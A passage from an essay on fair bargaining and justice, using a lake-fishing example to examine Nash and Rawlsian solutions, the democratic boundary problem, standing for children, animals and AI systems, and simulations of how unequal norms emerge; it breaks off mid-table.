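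Luke would do no better under the other solutions. Nash's gives Matthew 13 evenings out of 14, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 7 out of 11. If silence were the fallback, however, equal gains in Braithwaite's unit would reverse his result, giving Matthew 17 evenings and Luke 26. Matthew therefore gets the larger share under Braithwaite's method because the musicians would otherwise both play, which bothers him less than it bothers Luke.

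Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example to show what is wrong with his analysis. Suppose Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin at the same time. Matthew then loses nothing if the talks fail, so by the same analysis he may drum whenever he likes. Rawls thought that division by threat was "hardly the principle of fairness". He objected that Braithwaite took the men's preferences and positions as given and offered the result as an account of what is fair. He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as a description of how amoral egoists might behave. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote more generally that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

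### Why a better fallback might not justify a larger share

Fallbacks often come from luck or past wrongs. Rawls held that a fair agreement has to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, including those from wealth, political power and natural talent (discussed in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Gauthier's proviso would still let village A use a natural spring to get 70 of the 100 fish, although nobody in A put it there. Even if A's grandparents dug the pond, today's villagers would benefit from it by luck, because nobody chooses their grandparents.

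Nozick replied to arguments of this kind that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. Nobody earns their kidneys, but few of us think that others may therefore share them out. This is a good defence of A's right to fish its pond, but it doesn't follow that the pond should also bring A more of the lake, which neither village made. Yet if A may go on fishing the pond, it may also turn down an offer of 30 from the lake, so it is hard in practice to protect A's right to the pond without letting the pond increase A's share of the lake.

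A further argument is that predicting what people will accept doesn't give them a reason to accept it. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen pointed out that workers may agree to very low wages when jobs are scarce because they might otherwise starve. Suppose a worker and an employer can produce goods worth 100 a week together. Without an agreement, the employer would still make 80 with machines and the worker would have nothing. Nash's solution gives each of them a gain of 10, so the employer gets 90 and the worker gets 10. Sen allowed that Nash's solution might predict such a wage but denied that this made the wage desirable. Equal gains can leave a worker exploited if she started from a weak enough position. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he considered similar problems within families, where a woman's share may depend on how much others think she contributes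 as well as on how she would live if the household broke up.

The worker's agreement may not make the deal acceptable. Many economists hold that governments shouldn't stop adults from making a voluntary contract that harms nobody else. Basu (2007) objects in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* that this principle is ill-defined, partly because it assumes we know what "voluntary" means. Even a clearly voluntary exchange may be unacceptable. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives the example of someone who sells himself into slavery to pay off his debts. Both he and the buyer might gain, yet morality and the law forbid it.

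These examples are persuasive partly because the weaker party ends up in a terrible position. A bargaining theorist could respond by guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moehler has refined Nash's solution in this way. Suppose B's people can live comfortably on 30 fish. Sen's complaint about starvation no longer applies, but they can still ask why each person in A should get more than five times as much as each of them.

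Rawls thought that people who share a practice should be able to answer such questions by appealing to principles that each can reasonably accept. If the practice is fair, they can face one another openly. Otherwise, their relations will seem to them to rest partly on force. A can tell someone in B that she gets less because her village had nothing else to live on. This explains why B signed, but it justifies her smaller share only if she accepts her own need as a reason for having less. A might add that it would accept the same principle if B had the pond. That would be consistent, but A risks very little by saying so while the pond is on its side of the hill.

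### Choosing terms without using one's position

In 1958, Rawls proposed that people should settle how to judge complaints before they hear any. Each person proposes principles, and whatever they all accept will bind them in future cases whose details they can't foresee. Someone who proposes a principle because it suits him today may suffer from it later, so he would do better to choose principles as if an enemy were going to assign him his place.

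This works only if people's positions are likely to change. If A knows that its spring has never run dry, it can propose that parties with better fallbacks should get larger shares and expect to benefit for generations. Rawls also assumed that the parties were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others, which removes much of the problem.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls introduced a stronger device, the *veil of ignorance*. The parties choose principles without knowing their own place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life, although they know general facts about how societies work. A villager behind the veil doesn't know whether she lives in A or B, so she has no reason to favour whoever has the pond.

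In Harsanyi's similar argument, someone with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average utility. Rawls thought that the parties had no basis for such probabilities and were choosing terms for their whole lives, so they should focus on the worst position each principle allows. On the lake, the smallest share is largest when each of the thousand people gets a tenth of a fish. A's 300 people then get 30 fish and B's 700 get 70. Treating people equally therefore favours the larger village, and the pond doesn't affect the split.

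The veil removes bargaining as well as bargaining power. Everyone behind it has the same information and the same reasons, so in principle one person could make the choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Calling the result an agreement is therefore a little misleading, and nobody has to keep a promise merely because she would have made it behind a veil. The veil makes more sense as a way to check whether a principle depends on special pleading.

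Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) begins with the trumpeter's case and contrasts two accounts of justice. On the first, justice consists of limits on self-interest that are to everyone's advantage. The second, which Barry defends, connects justice with impartiality. Pelligra explains in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail* that this account requires principles that well-informed people in conditions of equality could not reasonably reject. The equality is moral, so people may know who they are and differ in strength and wealth, but they can't use those differences to get their way.

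Pelligra illustrates the contrast with a worker who accepts compulsory overtime because her employer might otherwise not renew her contract. Both sides gain from the agreement, but she would lose far more than the company without it. A poor town that accepts a polluting factory is in a similar position if the factory's owner can choose among dozens of other towns. In both cases, the weaker side accepts terms it would have good reason to reject if it had a decent alternative.

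Someone in B can reject 70–30 because only the pond supports it, but someone in A could try to reject 30–70 because she would eat better at home. Barry's test rules out her objection only if we already think a better fallback is a bad reason for a larger share, which is the point in dispute. The test helps set out the argument between the villages, but its result depends on what we mean by "reasonably" rejecting a split.

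In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry added a third account, justice as reciprocity, and again preferred impartiality. *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* (2009) examines what these three accounts are competing over. They may partly concern different problems. A selfish villager wants to know why she should comply with a norm at all, and mutual advantage may give her a reason. A villager who already wants to deal fairly with her neighbours needs to know which terms are fair, and the size of A's pond may be irrelevant to her.

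### An equal starting point

Another way to exclude bargaining power is to change what people compare an agreement with. Rawls asked his readers to use as a benchmark an imagined arrangement in which everyone has the same rights, income and wealth. Inequalities are acceptable if they make everyone better off than they would be under it.

Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, divide the argument into two stages. The first starts from equality because differences in talent and other endowments are morally arbitrary. The second allows a departure from equality when everybody gains by it, since it would be irrational to refuse. Many departures might meet this condition, so the argument is for the most equal of the efficient arrangements that benefit everybody. Following Barry, they take this to be the arrangement required by Rawls's *difference principle*,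 under which inequalities of income and wealth must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

On the lake, the second stage changes nothing, because no departure from 30–70 could benefit both villages. The argument becomes more interesting when the way people divide the catch affects its size. Suppose a fleet has equal numbers of skippers and deckhands, and the skippers work harder if they keep more of what they earn. Lower taxes on the skippers then lead to these incomes per person:

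| | Skippers | Deckhands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best for the deckhands | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Highest average | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| Best for the skippers | 32 | 11 | 21.5 |

The difference principle selects 20 and 16. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls defended this kind of choice by appealing to reciprocity. If the fleet starts from equality and gradually lowers the tax, both groups gain until they reach 20 and 16. After that, the skippers can gain only at the deckhands' expense. The skippers show their commitment to reciprocity by agreeing to stop there.

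Otsuka objects that this depends on the order in which the fleet considers its options. A direct move from equal incomes to 30 and 14 also benefits both groups. If that arrangement then becomes the benchmark, a move to 20 and 16 helps the deckhands at the skippers' expense. Each row in the table corresponds to a tax rate, and the fleet need not start with the highest rate and lower it in small steps. If every option is instead compared with equality, all three unequal arrangements benefit both groups. Otsuka's objection therefore defeats this argument for the difference principle but does not rule out other defences of it.

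Otsuka thinks the natural way to repair Rawls's argument leads to maximizing average income above a decent minimum, which here could mean incomes of 30 and 14. He still defends the difference principle by appealing to a more personal kind of reciprocity, which gives weight to whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. Either way, an equal starting point keeps the pond out of the benchmark, but people still need a principle for dividing what they gain by moving away from equality.

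G. A. Cohen attacked the argument from the other side, asking how talents that are too arbitrary to justify unequal incomes at the first stage can justify them at the second. Fisher and McClennen reply that it would be irrational to prefer the equal arrangement when everyone does better under the unequal one. A deckhand would be foolish to choose 10 over 16. But a skipper and a deckhand who earn 20 and 16 produce 36 between them, so each could have 18 if the skipper worked as hard for equal pay. If he refuses only because he can get more, his extra income looks a lot like a threat advantage. Rawls allowed in 1958 that people might regard such incentives as concessions to human nature. The worry is weaker where higher pay covers the cost of training or compensates for harder work.

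### What a bargaining theorist can reply

Rawls's remark about threat advantage is plausible, but it isn't an argument. Wages, rents and treaties all depend on what the parties could get elsewhere, and most people don't think they are all unjust. If morality is a way to settle conflicts to everyone's advantage, stronger parties apparently have to gain enough from it to make agreement worthwhile. Anyone who thinks morality both benefits everyone and ignores bargaining power has to explain how that is possible.

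Part of the answer is that Rawls applied his principles to practices, not to each transaction within them. Two people can haggle over a bicycle without injustice if the surrounding rules protect them from fraud and destitution. A norm for a lake that two villages depend on is more like one of those rules. Rawls also measured advantage from an equal division. By that measure, A loses nothing under 30–70, but A's people would still eat better at their pond. The bargaining theorist is therefore right that equal treatment can't guarantee every party a gain over its actual fallback. This is a drawback of the view, but it doesn't show that A has a fair claim to 70.

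A more practical reply is that A might not keep terms that ignore its position. Rawls thought that people who knowingly accept the benefits of a fair practice have a duty of *fair play* to do their part when their turn comes. This duty would apply to someone from A who fished under the norm in good seasons and went back to her pond as soon as it required her to hold back, but not to a village that never joined. Barry relied on people's wish to be able to defend their conduct to others, which may be strong among neighbours but isn't universal.

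If A's people lack that wish, insisting on 30–70 will leave B with nothing, so B would be wise to offer them at least 40. B can do this without changing its mind about what is fair. A shopkeeper may be wise to pay protection money, but this doesn't give the gang a right to it. The comparison is harsh on A, which only threatens to go home, but it shows the difference between what B has reason to offer and what A has a claim to receive.

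The most constructive reply keeps the bargaining but changes the disagreement points, which are what the parties fall back on if they fail to agree. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, proposes a moral rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian altruism. Rational agents use the rule to select the highest disagreement points as rights, which equalises their bargaining power. Studtmann also derives a "Kantian solution" for dividing the gains. It satisfies scale invariance, a strong form of monotonicity, and contraction consistency (Nash's independence condition). None of the three solutions compared earlier has all of these properties. However, the Kantian solution isn't always feasible, so it serves as an ideal that Nash's solution and others can only approach.

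The villages could try something similar by giving every villager a right to an equal share of the pond's yield if the talks fail. The fallbacks would then be 12 for A and 28 for B instead of 40 and 0. Nash's solution would divide the remaining 60 equally, giving A 42 and B 58. With population weights, it would give A 30 and B 70, which is an equal share per person. If the right belonged to the villages instead of the villagers, each village would have a fallback of 20 and Nash's solution would give each 50, so equal bargaining power between the villages would not mean equal treatment of the people in them.

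Building rights into the fallbacks shows that Nash's formula needn't favour whoever started out stronger. But it answers Rawls's objection largely by accepting it, since the fallbacks now depend on a moral judgment about which rights to recognise, as they depended on the pond before, and Nash's formula can't supply that judgment. For the musicians, a right to quiet would make silence the fallback and give Luke more evenings, while a right to play at any hour would restore Matthew's advantage.

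Such rights must also hold when the talks break down. A would then have to hand over 28 of its 40 fish to people who had just rejected its offer. If nobody can make A hand them over, its real fallback is still 40 fish.

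## Agents who cannot bargain, and the unit of counting

Building rights into the fallbacks can protect a weak party, but only if that party has a place in the talks. Suppose a third village by the lake, C, has 500 people who drink the lake's water. They have no boats and no way to foul anyone's nets or break anyone's dam.

Villages A and B gut their catch on the shore, and the waste spoils village C's water. They could gut it inland, but the extra work would reduce the catch from 100 to 90. Clean water is worth 20 to C, on the same scale as the fish. If A and B bargain without C, Nash's solution gives them 70–30 for gutting on the shore and 65–25 for gutting inland. Both prefer the shore, so C loses its clean water and gets nothing from the agreement, although gutting inland would make the three villages better off by 10 in total.

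Adding up everyone's interests would favour clean water, but only if C's interests are included. Counting the thousand people in A and B equally would leave C out as completely as the bargain does.

### Who may vote on who may vote

The villages could vote on whether to let C's people vote. A has a selfish reason to say yes, because a majority of 1,500 voters is 751, so B's 700 people could no longer outvote everyone else. B has the same reason to say no. B keeps C out by 700 votes to 300 if only A and B take part, but C gets the vote by 800 to 700 if all three villages do. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, and a vote on which of the two should decide would also need an electorate.

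Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates it with the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on the treaty, while people in Great Britain had only their government to represent them. Two sincere democrats could disagree about who should have voted. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have considered those boundaries arbitrary.

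The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't settle such disputes, because a method for group decisions presupposes the group. Arrhenius finds this too pessimistic, because if democracy is a practical method for reaching some further goal, that goal also determines who should vote. A utilitarian, for example, would distribute votes to maximize well-being. The regress then ends in a moral argument instead of another referendum. This seems right, but people who disagree about the goal will still disagree about who should vote.

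### The all-affected principle

The best-known proposal for such a list is the *all-affected principle*, which gives people influence over the decisions that affect them. Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people like the principle for its simplicity. It also explains what is wrong with letting existing borders determine the list. Sweden, for example, built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Arrhenius points out that Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament and Danes had hardly any say, though Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. C is in much the same position as the Danes.

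Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argued that the principle can't pick the voters by whom the decision affects, because the decision depends on who votes. If the villages choose to gut their fish inland, C's water stays clean and C may seem to have no claim to a vote. So the electorate has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. The choice of options affects people too. If A leaves its plan for a tannery off the agenda, that affects whoever would have worked there. By this argument, the principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly every decision.

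Goodin accepts this as an ideal, and in *Democratically Binding* (2011) he would put no limit on who votes but would limit what they can vote on. Others have found the conclusion harder to accept. The political scientist Robert Dahl called the principle very likely the best general one available, then recalled a friend in Latin America who had said, half seriously, that his people should be able to vote in United States elections.

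The principle becomes more plausible, and helps C more, if influence depends on how much each person has at stake. If everyone had one vote, C's people would lose the vote on the fish waste by 1,000 to 500 and couldn't save their water. If votes were weighted in proportion to stakes, C would win, because it has 20 at stake against 10 for the other two villages together. The votes of people on the other side of the world would have a weight close to zero. But someone has to measure the stakes, and not everything that upsets people should count. Arrhenius gives the example of someone so disgusted by a neighbour's reading that his well-being suffers. He still shouldn't have any power over what the neighbour reads.

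A popular alternative, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone the law binds. Its defenders often expect it to keep electorates roughly as they are. Arrhenius doubts this, because on a natural reading a law binds anyone who could be prosecuted for breaking it. South African law would then bind a Swede who has never left Sweden, since she could be prosecuted if she went to South Africa and broke it. In the lake case, a narrow reading would exclude C, because fishing rules require nothing of people who can't fish. A broad reading would include C, but only because it includes everyone on Earth, and C's water makes no difference under either reading.

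In an essay for *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, which Bowman (2022) edited, Goodin argues that living near one another was a reason for people to make decisions together only because neighbours used to have the most frequent and far-reaching dealings with one another. People now also have such dealings over long distances, so the same reasoning supports votes for some people who live far away. In another essay, Ashwini Vasanthakumar proposes giving a say to people with a stake in whether a political community flourishes, which can include exiles. These proposals differ over distant foreigners, but anyone who considers stakes has a reason to include C.

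### Children, future people, animals and machines

C's people could speak for themselves if someone let them. On Baum's account, the designers of a process for combining values have to choose who gets standing. They must also decide about those who can't speak for themselves.

Societies routinely exclude children on the ground that they can't make reasoned judgments. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and the young often hold different views from their elders. Leaving them out may still do little damage if their parents have a vote, since parents invest heavily in their children's success.

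Future generations have less protection. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members, who may or may not care about what comes after them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6% (later gains count for more than present ones) to infinity (later gains count for nothing). Some of this spread came from what the studies asked about, but much of it apparently came from how they measured discounting.

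One could give the future more weight without creating new voters by reducing the weight of older people's votes, since younger villagers will live with the lake's norms for longer. Axel Gosseries examines this proposal in Bowman's collection and rejects it for now. Such a rule could damage the self-respect of older people, who often feel excluded already. It might also fail to give the future more weight, because if people's views change with age, today's old people may be the best guide to what today's young people will eventually want.

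Trustees could vote on behalf of future people instead, but someone has to decide which future people they represent. In the same collection, Arrhenius imagines a guardian angel for each future person and shows that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to *total utilitarianism*, which ranks populations by their total well-being, even when their sizes differ. For example, suppose one norm would lead to 1,000 future villagers with a well-being of 3 each, and another would lead to 4,000 different people with a well-being of 1 each. If every possible person has a trustee whose vote is weighted by how much that person would gain by living, the norm with more people wins by 4,000 to 3,000. The seemingly neutral decision to represent everybody therefore also settles the hard question of how many people there should be. This result assumes that people who never exist miss out on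 something, which many philosophers deny.

Animals can't tell us what they want, and nobody knows what it is like to be an animal of another species, so anyone who interprets their behaviour or brain scans has to make large assumptions. Baum thinks leaving them out would still be dangerous. If the machines that manage livestock learned their values only from people, they might continue the abuse of animals on factory farms or make it worse.

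AI systems would raise the opposite problem, because they are easy to copy. If each copy had a vote, copies could outnumber everyone else. Baum notes that excluding them merely because they would win resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. Weighting beings by sophistication would solve the problem for bacteria, but it would work against people if the machines were cleverer. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue in Bowman's collection that, to be included, an AI system would have to meet standards of both agency and *patiency*, the capacity to be harmed or benefited. They consider it uncertain whether any ever will.

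It would be unfair to make a thousand identical copies share a single vote if each copy has a life that can go well or badly. The 700 people in B also want the same division of the catch, and nobody thinks they should share one vote, because each of them has such a life. If the copies don't have such lives, even one vote may be too many for them.

### Changing the result by changing the people

If a rule counts whoever is present, people can change the result by changing who is present. With 1,500 voters, A and C can outvote B by 800 to 700. If B's people drove 101 people in A from their homes, B would win by 700 to 699, even though every remaining vote would still count equally.

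Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys ways to manipulate whose values an AI system follows. In an extreme case, one country builds a very powerful AI system to follow the combined values of everyone alive, while another spends its money on weapons. The second country then kills the entire population of the first, and the system adopts the killers' values because it counts only living people, as its designers intended.

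Less drastic methods include keeping people from voting, forcing a minority to assimilate, and raising or lowering a group's birth rate. Past violence also affects the count. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than others do. Without the genocides against them, they would make up a larger share of humanity, so a count of today's population gives less weight to those values. He argues that people who use such a count without some correction for this history in effect accept that might makes right.

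Banning every attempt to influence the count would go too far, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. Baum therefore wants a standard for telling good influence from bad, and he argues that it can't come from the combined values, because the influence has already changed them. He considers three grounds for condemning an act: it may violate the society's own decisions, make the counting process worse, or be wrong under an independent ethical theory. If the process is supposed to count all living adults, killing some of them doesn't make it worse, because the dead no longer have standing. In a country whose laws don't come from its people's choices, only an independent theory would then give grounds for condemning the killings.

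This is a strong argument against relying on a count alone, but it doesn't favour bargaining, because a village can immediately improve its bargaining position by destroying its neighbour's pond. Baum also acknowledges that other ethical frameworks are open to abuse.

### People with nothing to offer or withhold

C poses a more basic problem for bargaining. If the point of a norm is that everyone gains by following it, the fishers seem to have no reason to include people who can neither help nor harm them. David Hume accepted a version of this in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that if we lived among creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. Gauthier likewise accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

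Barry objected that we normally think justice matters most where power is very unequal. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), made a similar case on behalf of people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), Eriksson explains the worry that people who don't add to the gains from cooperation would have no claim of justice to any share of them.

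Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, calls this the Vulnerability Objection. According to Sugden (2021), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, Vanderschraaf applies this objection himself and thinks that Hume's theory and many others like it are not proper accounts of justice, because they exclude the vulnerable. He replies that a practice can benefit those who keep it going without requiring a contribution from everyone it helps. He supports this with a repeated game in which some people can help and others need help.

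A simplified numerical example of the lake shows how such a practice could be stable. Suppose each of the 1,500 people has a one-in-five chance of needing help in any season. Each act of help gives the recipient a benefit of 4 and the giver a loss of 1. Only the thousand people in A and B can help, and a lottery picks one of them for each person in need. On average, 300 people need help each season, so a fisher in A or B expects to lose 0.3 by helping and gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from being helped, for a net gain of 0.5.

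The rule is to help anyone in need, including people in C, except those who have broken the rule themselves. A fisher who turns away someone from C saves 1 today but loses an expected 0.5 in every later season. If her discount factor is 0.9, the loss is worth

0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5

so she does better to help. Her neighbours have no difficulty punishing a refusal, because ignoring her when she needs help saves them the cost of giving it.

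This works only if the fishers are patient, find out who has turned away whom, and treat a refusal to help someone in C as seriously as a refusal to help one of themselves. There must also be enough helpers. If C had 3,000 people, each fisher would expect to give up 0.8 and receive 0.8, and the practice would collapse.

The same game has another stable outcome, in which the rule covers only fishers. Each fisher then gives up 0.2 instead of 0.3 and gains 0.6 a season. So both rules can be self-enforcing, but fishers do better under the one that excludes C. They might want a rule that covers anyone who has ever fished, in case they become disabled, but this wouldn't help people who were never able to fish.

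*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the claim that such theories can't protect vulnerable people from the complaint that they don't guarantee protection. One possible case refutes the first claim, and Vanderschraaf provides one. But the paper concedes that theorists of mutual advantage can't offer a guarantee. In the lake example, what happens to C depends on which of two stable rules the fishers happen to follow, and mutual advantage among the fishers gives them a reason to prefer the rule that is worse for C.

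### Trustees and altruists

C might do better if some of the fishers cared about it. Suppose B's people do and A's don't. B could offer to let A keep 70 fish if both villages gut their fish inland, which would leave B with 20 instead of 30. B would lose 10 fish to protect water worth 20 to C, so it gains only if its people care about C's gains more than half as much as their own. Even then, B's people bear the whole loss, while A gets the same 70 fish either way. C also depends on B's people knowing what it needs and continuing to care.

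A trustee with a right to act for C would make C's position more secure, but the result depends on the trustee's powers. If C only has a right to clean water, A and B divide the smaller catch 65–25 and C keeps its water, worth 20. If the trustee can veto any agreement, C gets a share of the catch as well as its water. Without an agreement nobody lands any fish, so the water stays clean and C's fallback is 20. The smaller catch and the water are together worth 110, which is 50 more than the three fallbacks combined. Nash's solution divides this gain equally, so the catch is split into about 56.7 for A, 16.7 for B, and 16.7 for C.

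A veto therefore lets C, a village the others could otherwise ignore, charge them for permission to fish. Anyone who objects to A profiting from its pond should be uneasy about C profiting from a veto, though some people would call this fair because C lives by the lake too. A right to clean water protects the interest that gave C its claim, without adding a new source of bargaining power.

Trustees can also misrepresent the people or animals they speak for. C's people could correct such a trustee, but frogs and future people couldn't, so someone else would have to choose their trustees and check their work. C also can't force the other villages to appoint a trustee. Somebody with power has to think C deserves one, so trusteeship also starts from other people's concern. Its advantage is that C can still rely on it in seasons when that concern is weak, as long as the villages find it harder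 to abolish the office than to forget about C.

### Persons, villages or resources

Once C is included, the villages must still decide whether to count people or villages. With one vote per person, C has 500 of 1,500 votes, and with one vote per village it has one of three. If each village votes as a block, this makes no difference, because any two villages have a majority either way. The choice matters more when the number of villages can change. In the original talks between A and B, each had a veto and B got 30. If B's people had formed two villages with a veto each, Nash's solution would have divided the gain of 60 into three equal parts. B's people would then have received 40 in total instead of 30, and A would have received 60.

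Every unit of counting encourages people to produce more of what it counts. One vote per village rewards villages for splitting up, one vote per person rewards larger families, and one vote per boat rewards boat-building. Systems that learn from each contact with a user in effect count contacts. Baum describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to post vulgarities from a few people who kept talking to it, though many others didn't want it to.

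Counting by group is meant to protect small groups from large ones. The United States gives every state two senators, whatever its population, because small states feared domination by large ones in 1787. But the rule protects only minorities that have their own state. A like-minded minority spread across several large states gets nothing from it, whereas the proportional rules for electing a council would give it a share of the seats wherever its members lived.

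Markets weight people by their resources, so those with more money have more influence over what gets made. What people will pay shows how strongly they want something only if they are about equally rich, since a rich person may pay a great deal for something she hardly cares about. If votes were weighted by what each village already produces on its own, village A would get them all because of its pond.

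Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) lists a much wider range of units. The draft considers how a civilisation should behave if far more powerful beings or civilisations exist elsewhere and have developed norms among themselves. How much that civilisation's interests count might depend on whether votes are allotted per person, country, civilisation, joule of usable energy or elementary computing step. Extra votes might also go to civilisations that are older, are more powerful or have certain kinds of preferences.

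Bostrom doesn't choose between these. He argues that we shouldn't insist on the scheme that seems fairest or most appealing to us regardless of whether it conflicts with the wider order. He compares newcomers to a train passenger whose companions in a sleeping compartment all want the window open. She may have a moral reason to respect their wishes even if she is strong enough to close it. He also asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be a better judge of moral truth than much more capable beings.

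This kind of humility gives A a good reason not to declare boats the proper unit just because it owns most of them. It is less convincing as advice to C. Suppose A and B have long counted only people who fish. A newcomer who defers to the existing order would accept this, and so would a thirsty villager in C who did the same. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect power or resources, which fits his account of how the powerful shape norms. The train example is persuasive because the passengers have equal claims to the air in the compartment. Even if one had bought the other berths, her wishes wouldn't count for more. So having good reason not to choose the unit alone doesn't by itself give an agent reason to accept whatever scheme is already in force.

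### What could settle who counts

To argue that someone should have standing, we have to show that she has something to lose for her own sake. C's people do, because bad water makes them ill. Nobody has to listen to them because they have no boats, but the water still harms them. The same argument covers children and future people who will drink from the lake, and it extends to animals as far as they can suffer. For AI systems it depends on whether anything can be good or bad for them, which we can't find out by voting or negotiating. How much influence each should have, and whether through a vote, a trustee or a right, is a separate question that depends on what they can do and how much they have at stake.

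This argument won't persuade someone who thinks norms exist only to benefit those who can enforce them. It also leaves hard cases unresolved, such as people who will exist only if the villages choose one norm over another. But a procedure can't do better, since any vote on C's standing depends on who votes, and any bargain over it depends on who can refuse. A procedure can later correct its first list of who counts, but C's people can't vote for that correction until some of the people in A or B accept the argument.

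## Whether norms follow power: models, experiments and institutions

Village C's clean water depends on A and B keeping a norm that gives them less than they could take. Contractarians doubt that such norms last. They think people with bargaining power eventually use it, so a stable norm will reflect that power whether or not it should. Researchers have tested parts of this factual claim using simulations, laboratory games, household budgets and the history of trade talks.

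### How labels alone can produce unequal shares

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a population in which nobody has more bargaining power than anybody else. Agents meet in random pairs to divide 100, and each demands 30, 50 or 70. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent's own payoffs are:

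| | Opponent demands 30 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She demands 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **She demands 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **She demands 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent remembers what her most recent opponents demanded and expects the next one to behave like them. She usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff but occasionally picks one at random.

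Suppose she remembers 20 opponents, of whom nine demanded 70 and eleven demanded 50. Asking for 50 would bring her 50 × 11/20 = 27.5 on average, which is less than the 30 she can be sure of, so she asks for 30. Her opponent remembers this, and if he meets enough other people who ask for 30, he'll start asking for 70.

When all agents look alike, the only stable norm is for everyone to demand 50 out of 100. The population can still get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where some agents demand 70 and others demand 30. In one such state, agents each got only about a quarter of the total, because two agents who both demand 70 get nothing and two who both demand 30 leave 40 unclaimed.

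The researchers then labelled half the agents "dark" and half "light". The labels didn't affect abilities or payoffs, but agents now kept separate memories of how each kind of opponent had behaved. The simulations had 50 agents of each kind, a memory of 20 encounters and a one-in-five chance of a random demand. In one run, nearly everyone was sharing equally after 150 periods. In another, which started from different random memories, agents shared equally within each group after 225 periods, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones and light agents settled for 30. In a third, dark agents also dominated light ones, who by then were failing to agree among themselves.

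An unequal norm of this kind takes fewer accidents or acts of defiance to upset than an equal one. Under the equal norm, each agent remembers 20 demands of 50, and at least nine of these would have to change to 70 before she lowered her own demand to 30. Under the unequal norm, a dark agent remembers 20 demands of 30 from light opponents. If only six of these change to 50, asking for 70 brings her 70 × 14/20 = 49 on average, while asking for 50 brings 50 for certain, so she lowers her demand to 50. However, a light agent who defies the norm loses the 30 she would otherwise have received each time.

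This fits Axtell and colleagues' result that equal sharing is the most stable norm in the very long run if memories are long, the population is large and random demands are rare. But reaching that norm can take too long to matter. With ten unlabelled agents who remembered 13 encounters and chose at random a tenth of the time, escaping from a fractious state took more than 100,000 periods on average. Escapes from the unequal norm between dark and light agents were so rare, even in small populations, that the researchers didn't try to measure how long they took. These times depend on agents meeting at random across the whole population. If people deal mostly with their neighbours, a few of them can change their behaviour together and the new norm may spread much faster. *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza 2011) reports a detailed replication and examines possible biases in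 the original.

Peter Vanderschraaf, the philosopher who defended mutual advantage against the vulnerability objection, argued in 2018 that agents who learn from repeated bargaining can settle on many different divisions of the same good. Equal shares and equal gains in utility seemed especially likely to stand out, and equal gains tended to prevail when the two conflicted. For the two villages on the lake, equal shares would mean a 50–50 split, and equal gains over their fallbacks would mean 70–30.

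An unequal norm doesn't prove that the favoured group ever had more bargaining power. If A had taken 70 fish for a century, the cause might be the pond, or a few seasons of bad luck for B that nobody now remembers. This is a problem for anyone who defends an existing norm by arguing that it must reflect what the parties could get.

### What a better fallback changes

Power still matters in these models. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1993 that when two populations learn to bargain in much the same way, the most stable division in the long run is Nash's solution. A better fallback therefore leads to a larger share, even though nobody is trying to maximise the product of the two sides' gains.

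LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, give an example that shows how this works. In terms of the lake, suppose a fisher from A and one from B repeatedly divide a catch of 10, and each can ask for 4, 5 or 6. The fisher from A remembers four rounds, in which the other asked for 5 once and 6 three times. The fisher from B remembers her asking for 4 every time. To decide what to ask for, she adds up what each demand would have brought her over those four rounds:

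| Her demand | With a fallback of 0 | With a fallback of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 |

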